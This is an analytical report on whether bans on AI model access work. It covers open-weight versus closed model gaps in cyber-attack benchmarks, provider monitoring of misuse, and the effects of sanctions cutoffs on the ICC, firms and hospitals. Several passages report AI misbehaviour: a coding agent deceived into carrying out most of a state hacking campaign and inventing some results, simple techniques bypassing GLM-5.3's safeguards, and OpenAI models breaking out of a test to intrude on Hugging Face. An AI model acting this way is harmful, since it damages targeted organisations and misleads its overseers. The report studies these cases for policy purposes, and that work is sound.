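| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
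| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |

The measurements cannot be combined into a trend because they use different tests and models. AISI's results do allow one comparison over time. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

Public tests probably make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally. All of these measurements also leave out models that American companies have built but not released, so they understate the companies' lead. Banning customers does not affect that part of the lead, because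 customers cannot use unreleased models.

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and the best American one is about three months behind them. An American law against publishing weights would therefore not affect the leading open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Washington debated such a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### The test of Kimi K3

The overall gap between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to the gap in hacking, the ability that American officials most want to deny adversaries. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Lambert thought no open model had come so close to the frontier since early 2025. A week after the release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that the model was a good deal further behind the frontier at serious hacking.

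The institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Early milestones include crashing the program, and later ones include reading and changing its memory at will. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

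Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. But its score came entirely from partial progress. It did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on 20 of them on average. Zero successes in 41 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, which is still far below the closed models' rate of nearly half.

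The other test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and the full attack has 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. The test had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route through the network. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it initial access.

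Moonshot's safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American companies' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of ability, but an adversary with an ordinary account at an American provider would have run into filters and would not have had the model that scored 20 out of 41. A ban on ordinary accounts therefore holds back such an adversary less than the scores suggest, and much less than being denied the versions with fewer filters, which only vetted partners can use.

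Kimi K3's overall cyber rating also rested on this one benchmark, because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run. Woodward and Rogoyski mention both caveats but still read the results as evidence of a real but narrowing gap.

### GLM-5.3 a month later

The gap in exploit-building shrank sharply within a month. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. The model scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, as ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported, more than twice its predecessor's score. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, it scored 84.5 percent, just above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8 percent.

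Outside testers confirmed the improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Attack-code ability of Chinese open model GLM-5.3 more than twice its predecessor's* (2026). Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits without human help. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but safeguards on published weights are almost inherently weak, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to drop them.

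The closed models kept a lead on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 multi-stage scenarios, and it completed 3 of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. But many harmful uses do not need the longest attacks. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at about 1,000 dollars each.

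The Decoder, an AI news site, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits. This is plausible because American models block most such requests, so their answers contain few finished exploits for another model to learn from. Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, which requires computing power and skilled staff but no American model. If this practice caused its improvement, even a perfectly enforced ban on American models would not have prevented it.

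### Shutting spies out or watching them

Hosting a model helps defenders because the provider can see what its users do. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using its coding agent to break into other organisations, and attributed the operation with high confidence to the Chinese state. It made the case public that November. Woodward and Rogoyski call this the first reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale. The operators told the model it was doing defensive testing, and it then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. A small number of the attempts succeeded. The model also invented some of its results, so people had to check them.

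Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but this ban did not stop the group from using it for the campaign. Anthropic found the group through its own records. By its account, the company spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closed accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and worked with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider would have had any records. UK AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it.

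So cutting an attacker off has a cost, which depends on what the attacker does next. Let *H* be the harm a group would do with a closed model and no monitoring, *K* the harm it would do with an open-weight model, and *s* the share of the harm that the provider's monitoring prevents. Keeping the group on the closed model does less damage when

(1 − *s*) × *H* < *K*.

Suppose a group would break into ten organisations a year using a closed model and six using an open one. Letting the group use the closed model would lead to fewer break-ins than banning it only if monitoring prevented more than four of the ten. If open models improved enough to allow nine break-ins, preventing two would be enough. As the gap between the models narrows, monitoring the group becomes more useful relative to banning it.

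A provider that knowingly helped an attack would be partly responsible for it and might face prosecution, so it can't just let spies carry on. In practice, it can close an account at once or after a few days of investigation, and Anthropic's ten-day investigation seems to have been worthwhile.

Lifting a ban on a whole country would give a government less insight than the espionage case suggests. Such a ban mostly removes honest users, whose requests would not have revealed any espionage. Determined users stay under false identities, so the provider can still see their requests but finds it harder to tell who they are.

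### Time gained and customers lost

The best evidence that denying access gains useful time comes from Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Fasano and colleagues report that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. This restriction was much stricter than a ban on China, since it also excluded nearly every American. The figure also doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities were fixed. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI already finds vulnerabilities faster than organisations can fix them. If so, a longer head start would mainly add to the number left unfixed. By late October 2026 a wave of serious disclosures was being called "Black October", and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports that the people who respond to such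 emergencies were under strain.

Bans do not seem to raise costs for Chinese users. UK AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one full attempt on the simulated company network cost about 85 dollars with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and 1.19 dollars with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The cheaper models got less far, so cost per success favours them less, but money is hardly what stops an attacker here. Running a model privately costs more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, and just loading them would fill about 14 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. Restrictions on chips and chip rental may therefore deny such users more than restrictions on models do.

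The bans cost the companies sales. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* in September 2025 that the ownership rule would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Graylin and Rosenwasser see a larger loss in customers leaving American providers altogether. They report that Chinese open-weight models carried less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. Most of that rise came before the June order, and low prices would explain much of it. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch models, while large companies tend to buy directly from a provider. Still, the figures show that a substitute is available and that many people find it good enough.

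Defenders use open-weight models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test with reduced safeguards and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face fended off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued prematurely in June that open-weight models had already made it pointless to restrict closed ones. A month later, the Kimi K3 test showed a large gap in the skill that matters most. The argument is stronger after GLM-5.3, though a lead of about half a year in cyber skills still has some value to defenders who use it to repair software. The general bans on Chinese customers are harder to justify as a way to deny access to AI capabilities. They hold back ordinary users by three or four months at most, competitors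 serve some of the blocked customers, and the users the US government fears most have found ways to get access. A better justification is that the bans may slow distillation, but the public evidence cannot yet show whether they do.

Adversaries without strong AI developers of their own are no longer much worse off than China. The EU bars its providers from selling hosted models to Russian companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve Russia, Iran or North Korea. But anyone in those countries with enough chips can download and run GLM-5.3, and its developer, Z.ai, cannot take it back.

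## What happens to a single institution that is cut off?

When a whole country is banned, thousands of customers look for substitutes, and some find them. A single institution that loses its email or bank accounts has to cope alone, often while its suppliers are still working out what the law requires of them. In recent years this has happened to an international court, an Indian oil refiner and a Dutch bank. Designers in Venezuela and programmers in Iran and Crimea have gone through something similar, one account at a time. They all lost services such as email, office software, code storage and payments, not AI models, but the same kinds of order can also apply to a hosted model.

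### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC), in The Hague, tries people accused of genocide, war crimes and similar offences. In 2024 it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its then defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Neither Israel nor the United States belongs to the court, and on 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on it. The sanctions first affected the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. An American who supplies a sanctioned person with money, goods or technology risks up to twenty years in prison and a fine of a million dollars, according to JusticeInfo's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

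The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had blocked Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. There is no sign that he got the old account back.

Microsoft has since disputed this account in different ways. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company's actions did not involve ending services to the court. *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that a spokesperson told the German technology site heise online that Microsoft had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to "excluding the sanctioned official". That wording does not specify who excluded him. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* relays a version in which the court itself moved Khan to Proton.

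A Microsoft representative then told the British parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had turned off the account. The company later apologised for an inaccuracy and asked the committee to correct the record, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft still maintains that it never suspended services to the court and that the court decides which of its staff have access.

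Chavez attributes the correction to reports that Microsoft had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely. If those reports are right, the court had no real choice, and the AP's version is the better description of what happened. Much of what Microsoft said would still be literally true, because the court disabled the account and Microsoft went on serving the court.

The German magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, cited by heise online, reported that Microsoft's lawyers now regard the company as merely the supplier of a technical platform. On that view, the customer must decide whether an employee under sanctions keeps an account, and Microsoft would not step in again. Microsoft has an interest in this view, which would also help a court in The Hague, because American sanctions law does not bind the court as it binds Microsoft. But no judge appears to have ruled on this theory,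 and Microsoft's lawyers could change their minds if the US Treasury disagreed.

The United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, two deputy prosecutors and two more judges in August, and another two judges in December. The cutoff also affected their private lives. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge sanctioned in August, told the newspaper *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France.

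The court itself suffered mainly from uncertainty in the first year. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading who studies the prosecutor's use of technology, told JusticeInfo that work in the prosecutor's office slowed for some months because staff did not know what might count as a breach. Some staff reportedly lost access to complete case files. Reuters reported that the court was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop serving it. Investigations still continued.

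The court had good reason to make copies. Its prosecutors manage and analyse evidence with RelativityOne, cloud software from a Chicago company, and store it in eVault, from a company in Boston. Witnesses and governments submit material through a portal that uses AI to help sort it. The RelativityOne contract is worth 2.5 million dollars over five years, so cutting off the court would cost the vendor about half a million dollars a year, but it could leave prosecutors unable to work through the evidence in their cases.

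On 31 October 2025 the court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. According to the Russian technology site CNews, it decided in September 2026 to stop using every system whose owner falls under American jurisdiction. The rest of that plan is harder than replacing office software, and the court has not said how far along it is.

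A European supplier can also leave. In September 2026, before the United States had sanctioned the court itself, the Dutch company ProcoliX gave up its contracts to provide the court with cloud services and secure email, CNews reported. The Dutch government had been talking to suppliers since at least the previous December to prevent such overcompliance. Gert-Jan Knops, a defence lawyer at the court, said in the same month that Microsoft had also ended its cooperation with the court, according to Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026). Azernews took the claim from the Russian state agency TASS, and neither Microsoft nor the court appears to have confirmed it.

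On 9 October 2026 the United States put the whole International Criminal Court on its sanctions list. Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate", as Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reported. But the same day the Treasury's sanctions office issued four general licences, which are published permissions that anyone may use without applying (OFAC, *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses*, 2026). One allows the transactions that keep the court running to continue for 180 days, until early April 2027. The others cover pensions, certain detainees, and telecommunications and enterprise software.

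The software licence has no end date. Sputnik's *ICC Can Keep Working with American IT Companies Despite Sanctions* (2026), a Russian state media report based on a Dutch newspaper's story, adds that American companies may keep supplying, developing and maintaining the court's software and may be paid from its frozen accounts. The State Department told the newspaper that it often grants exemptions that serve American economic and security interests. A source told JusticeInfo that some member countries had warned Washington that sanctions on the whole court would hurt American companies too. If that warning helped, the prospect of losses to those companies did more to protect the court than arguments about international justice.

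The listing also puts coercive pressure on the court's member countries, with a deadline of 180 days. The State Department said this period would give them time to show progress on American objections to the court. After that, the court may have trouble paying staff and suppliers even if its computers work. Three judges are suing to overturn their own listings and the executive order behind them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The EU could also apply its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister calls this the "nuclear option", according to Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026). Britain was still considering "practical ways to support the ICC" on 3 November, according to UK Parliament's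 *International Criminal Court* (2026).

### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner in which Rosneft, Russia's state oil company, holds 49.13 percent. On 18 July 2025, as part of new sanctions against Russia, the EU added Nayara to its asset-freeze list on the ground that its exports of refined products helped Russia earn money from oil. Rosneft's share is just under half, so the EU could not simply treat Nayara as Rosneft's property and listed it by name.

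Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other office software. Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court, arguing that Microsoft had acted without notice and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. The Indian government said that it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions". In late July, just before the hearing, Microsoft restored the services.

The outage hampered Nayara's daily work, but the listing very probably did more damage by disrupting its shipping. Christakis reports that shippers and insurers backed away, that tanker traffic became disorderly and that the company reportedly refined less oil. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the cost of the outage from the cost of the disrupted shipping.

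It is unclear whether the lawsuit or Microsoft's talks with the EU ended the suspension. Nayara was still on the list when its email came back, so the law had not changed. Either the EU had privately told Microsoft that the service was permissible, or Microsoft had reached that conclusion on its own. In both cases the outage lasted until Microsoft was confident about the rules, and the court date gave it a reason to hurry.

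The same tactic would do little against the shippers and insurers. Microsoft had a continuing contract with Nayara and a business in India to protect, but a foreign shipowner who declines the next cargo may not have broken any contract. An Indian judge probably couldn't order him to send a tanker.

### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Amsterdam Trade Bank was a Dutch subsidiary of Alfa Bank, one of Russia's largest banks. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Alfa Bank. Under American rules, a freeze on an owner also covers any company in which it holds at least half, so the sanctions applied to the Dutch bank even though the EU had not sanctioned it. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. It went bankrupt in April 2022.

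The bank was solvent, meaning it owned more than it owed. A bank that has lent out 1.1 billion euros and owes its depositors 1 billion, for example, is worth 100 million on paper. But borrowers' repayments arrive in accounts at other banks, and depositors' withdrawals leave from them. If those banks freeze the accounts, the bank still has the money but can't use it to pay anyone. Losing its software at the same time also makes it harder to keep records of who is owed what.

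No single supplier's withdrawal had to be decisive. Suppose that a bank needs five outside services to function, and that each supplier, acting independently, has an 80 percent chance of finding a lawful way to continue within a week. The chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Nayara had to bring back only one software supplier before it could send email again. Amsterdam Trade Bank would have had to persuade its banks and its software companies more or less at once, because its depositors would not have waited for legal opinions.

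The public record does not show whether the bank would have survived if its computers had kept running while its accounts were frozen. It probably would not have, since a bank that cannot make payments has little use for software. The case is therefore good evidence that foreign sanctions can cause a lawful European institution to collapse, but weaker evidence that a digital cutoff alone can do so.

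The Swiss bank MBaer shut down even faster. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for it. Chavez notes that the next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. MBaer was already in serious trouble in Switzerland, so the American proposal seems to have removed its last reason to continue the appeal.

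### Suspending first and obtaining a licence later

In August 2019 President Trump froze the property of the Venezuelan government. That October Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, announced that it would close its online services to everyone in Venezuela, including designers with no connection to the government. It talked to American officials, obtained a licence within weeks and restored the service. No public estimate exists of what its customers lost in the meantime, but a freelance designer who misses a few deadlines can lose clients permanently.

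In July 2019 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Crimea and Syria to comply with American sanctions. Users could still open public projects, but they lost access to private ones and to paid features. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said the company did not believe the law allowed it to warn users in advance. In January 2021, about seventeen months after the restrictions began, GitHub announced that it had a licence to offer its full service in Iran again. The licence did not cover Crimea.

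Both companies suspended service first because breaching the sanctions would have harmed them far more than annoying some customers. The suspensions probably lasted different lengths of time because the sanctions had different aims. The Venezuelan order targeted a government, so letting private customers use Photoshop did not undermine it. The sanctions on Iran and Crimea were meant to isolate whole territories, so GitHub needed the American government to make an exception to its own policy.

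### Who was hit, and what brought the service back

| Case | Intended target | Who lost a service | Warning | What restored it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | Khan | Khan | None known | Nothing, he changed provider | Apparently for good |
| ICC, 2026 | The court | The court, when ProcoliX left | Weeks of threats, then 180 days for most dealings | Software licence on the day of the listing | Still unfolding |
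| Nayara, 2025 | Russia's oil income | Nayara's staff | None, by Nayara's account | Lawsuit and talks with the EU | Days |
| Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022 | Its Russian parent | The bank and its customers | Unclear | Nothing | For good |
| Adobe, 2019 | Venezuela's government | All Adobe's customers in the country | Public announcement | US licence | Weeks |
| GitHub in Iran, 2019 | Iran | Private programmers | None | US licence | About 17 months |
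| GitHub in Crimea, 2019 | Russia's hold on Crimea | Private programmers | None | Not covered by the 2021 licence | At least 17 months |

In most of these cases, the people who lost a service were not the government's targets. The exceptions are Khan, Nayara and the court in 2026, because governments had listed them by name. Even in those cases the effects could spread. Khan's colleagues, for example, had to work out whether they could still share files with him.

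The people who were cut off by accident also had the weakest means of appeal. Someone on a sanctions list can ask the government that listed them to remove their name, or can sue, as the three judges are doing. A Venezuelan designer was not on any list, so a judge had no decision about the designer to overturn. Customers like this can only complain to the provider, which is usually itself waiting for the government. Nayara did better than most because it was large enough to sue at once and had a court in its own country that Microsoft took seriously.

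Warning periods have grown since Khan's case, at least in the American sanctions on the court. The first general licence in that programme dates from June 2025, when OFAC allowed time to wind down dealings with four newly listed judges, as *Counter Narcotics Designations; International Criminal Court-related Designations* records, so there was no such licence when Khan was listed. When the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer were added to the list on 18 August 2026, OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave companies until 17 September. The court as a whole got six months, and its software got an exemption with no end date.

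A wind-down period helps the target only if it has another service to move to. Khan could open a new mailbox in an afternoon, but a prosecutor's office cannot move years of indexed evidence to a new system in thirty days, and might not manage it in 180. Having an alternative ready shortens an outage more reliably than a lawsuit or a licence because it does not depend on anyone else's decision. For this reason, the court was right to back up its evidence early, even though Microsoft had promised to keep providing its services.

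Issuing the licence before the service stops, as OFAC did for the court's software in October, removes the legal reason for a precautionary suspension but does not force any company to continue. ProcoliX had already left, and a supplier worried about its bank, its American customers or the next order from Washington may still prefer to drop a difficult client. The Treasury can also withdraw the licence at any time.

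### Are such cutoffs rare and narrow?

Christakis wrote in September 2025 that governments had used this power "very rarely and in a narrow and targeted manner". He is right that a European company chosen at random is very unlikely to lose its cloud account because of sanctions. American companies dominate the European cloud market, yet only a few cases involving European institutions are known.

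Cutoffs look rare partly because counts of notable cases miss many of them. Khan's story came out because journalists found it, and Nayara's because the company sued. A small firm that loses its account after somebody buys a stake in it has little reason to tell a newspaper, and its provider has even less. Such counts also do not include the thousands of people and organisations on American sanctions lists, who normally lose access to American services.

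Christakis's own examples don't support the word "narrow". He describes Adobe's announcement as a loss of tools across a whole country, and he counts GitHub in Iran among the episodes that "look and feel like a digital kill switch". In 2024 Microsoft and Amazon were preparing to withdraw cloud services from corporate customers throughout Russia. Since he wrote, the American order of June 2026 has cut off every user in the world from a model, and the sanctions on the court have expanded from individual officials to the entire institution. It would be more accurate to say that governments usually aim at a narrow target, and providers and banks then decide how far the damage spreads.

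Cut-offs are also much rarer for some organisations than for others, which matters for anyone deciding whether to prepare. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 organisations have an owner or senior official on a sanctions list. In one year, ten organisations lose an important service, and eight of them are among the 50. The average risk is 0.01 percent, but it is 16 percent for the 50 and about 0.002 percent for everyone else. The parcel company in the earlier example should buy its standby system if its risk is above 4.6 percent. By that test, all 50 should prepare, and nearly everyone else can save the money.

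An organisation can move from the safe group to the exposed one without doing anything. Amsterdam Trade Bank had the same owner in 2021 as in 2022. The judges in The Hague became targets because of their rulings, and the refinery because Europe changed its policy on Russian oil. The June 2026 order made estimates of exposure even less reliable, because it applied to the model regardless of who its customers were.

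## What happens when hospitals and essential services lose a digital tool?

An ordinary office that loses an AI model because of a dispute between others could try another model the same afternoon. Hospitals, ambulance dispatchers and grid operators are safety-critical users, meaning that their loss of a service can lead to deaths or interrupt essential services. They have to show that a substitute is safe before relying on it, which can take weeks. Meanwhile, their staff must work by older methods, if they still know them and there are enough people.

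Nobody appears to have published a study of a hospital that lost a hosted AI model under a government order. The evidence comes instead from accidental computer failures, Italy's month-long block of ChatGPT in 2023, and trials in which doctors stopped using AI.

### Replacing one model in a hospital

An imaginary Belgian hospital whose triage software runs on an American model would have a lot to do if it lost access to that model.

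On the first morning, the AI model's suggestions stop, and nurses go back to judging urgency with the scale they learned in training. The software firm needs two days to find every program that used the model, including forgotten ones. Greenberg Traurig advised clients in June to look for alternative names for the model, automatic routing and test systems that still pointed to it.

The firm then has to choose a replacement, and other American models may fall under the same order. Whichever model it picks, a new company will process notes about patients' health, so the hospital needs a new data-protection agreement and its lawyers have to check where the notes will go. Even if everyone hurries, this takes a week.

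Next the firm adapts the instructions it had refined by trial and error on the old model. Suppose the old model marked 10 percent of patients as urgent and the new one marks 16 percent. In a department with 150 patients a day, doctors now have 24 people to see immediately instead of 15. The new model may be more cautious or just worse, and the percentage doesn't show which. Adjusting the new model takes another week.

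Testing takes longer. If the hospital wants to be confident that the new model misses fewer than one urgent patient in a hundred, it needs to test the model on about 300 urgent cases without a single miss, because a statistical rule of thumb says that when a test on *n* cases turns up no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If one patient in twenty is urgent, collecting those cases takes 6,000 patients, or 40 days of arrivals. Using old records avoids the wait, but doctors still have to agree on the right answer for each case, so finishing the test in two weeks would be quick.

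Hospitals that skip this step may not notice a bad model for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

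The hospital then runs the new model for two weeks without showing nurses its suggestions, and compares those suggestions with the nurses' decisions. EU law treats software that guides diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, so the firm may also need approval for a significant change. Finally, the nurses need training, because people who trusted the old model may trust the new one too readily.

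An experiment in Sánchez's review shows how trust in an AI tool can lead radiologists to accept its mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the right rating 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The AI was simulated and made far more errors than real systems do, so the effect would not be the same size in a clinic. But if a hospital replaced the model in a tool without changing the interface, its staff would be in a similar position, because their trust would be based on the old model's suggestions.

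The whole replacement takes a little over seven weeks, including a week for training and about a week for programming. The hospital could overlap some steps, or decide that an untested model is better than none. For triage, it probably shouldn't use an untested model, since nurses can do the work themselves.

### When the old method no longer fits

The hospital can wait only if it still has the staff and the habits to work without the tool. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with nearly 106,000 participants in which AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and helped them find more cancers. If a clinic reduced its radiologists' hours to match and then lost the tool, it would have 56 hours of their time for every 100 hours of reading. Its radiologists would have to do 79 percent more work (100 ÷ 56 ≈ 1.79), or women would wait longer for their results.

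Some tasks, such as stroke treatment, cannot wait. In a trial at four American stroke centres, software that spots blocked arteries on brain scans and alerts the team shortened the time to the start of treatment by about 11 minutes. The trial measured the gain from having the software, so the delay after a cutoff can only be inferred. It would be about 11 minutes if staff returned smoothly to the old routine, and longer if they had stopped using the old telephone chain or new staff had never learned it.

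Hospitals keep downtime procedures, usually paper forms and phone calls, for when their computers fail. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that hospitals often prepare poorly to use these procedures and that medical errors become more likely while staff rely on them. AI adds a difficulty, because a paper form can replace an electronic one but cannot replace an AI system that serves as a second reader of mammograms.

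### Computer failures in hospitals

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some factories and ports closed briefly, and the failure disrupted emergency services in several countries. The repair was simple, but someone had to do it by hand on each machine.

Tully and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet-facing systems every few hours to detect ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. This let them compare that day with the two weeks before and after. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34 percent) showed disruptions. The researchers found 1,098 separate services that had stopped responding and tried to identify each one by hand. At least 239 served patients directly, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn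 babies and reading health records. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff schedules. Most of the rest had little to do with care or could not be identified.

Of the hospitals whose internet addresses stopped responding, 58 percent recovered within six hours, and 8 percent were down for more than two days. The scans tested systems only from outside, so doctors inside may still have been able to use a system that appeared to be down. The scans cover mainly hospitals that use one brand of health-record software, and they are poor at detecting cloud services, which are the services a cutoff would remove. Tully and colleagues did not measure deaths, errors or delayed treatment, so any harm to patients can only be inferred from the kinds of systems that failed.

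The ransomware attack on Change Healthcare in February 2024 came closer to a cutoff. The company processes insurance claims and payments for much of American healthcare, and it disconnected its systems for weeks to contain the attack. Hospitals' own computers still worked, but they had lost an outside service they depended on. They could treat patients but struggled to get paid, which shows that losing a service with no clinical function can still threaten a hospital. Tully and colleagues cite the case as an example of national disruption.

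Attacks on a hospital's own systems cause much longer downtime than the CrowdStrike failure did. The downtime averages more than 24 days and costs about 10 million dollars, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure. In 2016 Hollywood Presbyterian, a hospital in Los Angeles, shut down for ten days and paid 17,000 dollars in bitcoin. British hospitals lost almost 20,000 appointments and 92 million pounds in four days during the WannaCry attack of 2017, according to *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a review for specialists who run heart-lung machines.

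These attacks are a better guide than the CrowdStrike outage to how long a cutoff might last, but a hospital would lose less in a cutoff. An attack can take away its records, laboratory results and phones all at once, while losing an AI model leaves those systems working. The loss would be greater if the order also covered the cloud company that hosts the records.

The harm also reaches neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) linked an attack on one healthcare organisation to disruptions in nearby emergency departments that were not attacked. It noted that researchers had hardly any data at the time on how such attacks affect patients. A legal order against a widely used model could be worse for neighbouring hospitals, because they may depend on the same model and lose it on the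 same day.

### What people do when an AI service is down

AI services fail often enough for researchers to study the effects. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there run programs that automatically exploit price differences. The blockchain records the release of each new program and every trade it makes, so Wu could separate building software from using it.

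On the day of an eight-hour AI service outage, the number of accounts releasing a new trading program fell by about a third. It was again a third lower two days later and recovered on the third day. Programs already in use traded as usual. Wu explains that traders use AI to write the programs but not to run them, because the programs have to act within milliseconds and a hosted model takes seconds to answer. The blockchain doesn't show which traders used which provider, so Wu infers their dependence on AI from the timing of the drop.

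A hospital can use the same AI model in two ways and be badly exposed to an outage in only one of them. If its IT staff use the model to write software, an outage delays the next version and patients notice nothing. If the model reads each nurse's note as it comes in, that function stops at once.

For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten heavy users of AI models in South Korea went without them for four working days and kept diaries. They put off some tasks and abandoned others, accepted lower standards in their writing, and underestimated how long the work would take. One of them worked overtime. Some were reluctant to burden colleagues by asking for help. They also reported understanding their work better and feeling that it was more their own. Six of the ten were students and all had volunteered, so the study is weak evidence of how common these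 reactions are. But postponing work and lowering standards, which helped the participants through the four days, are poor options for an emergency department.

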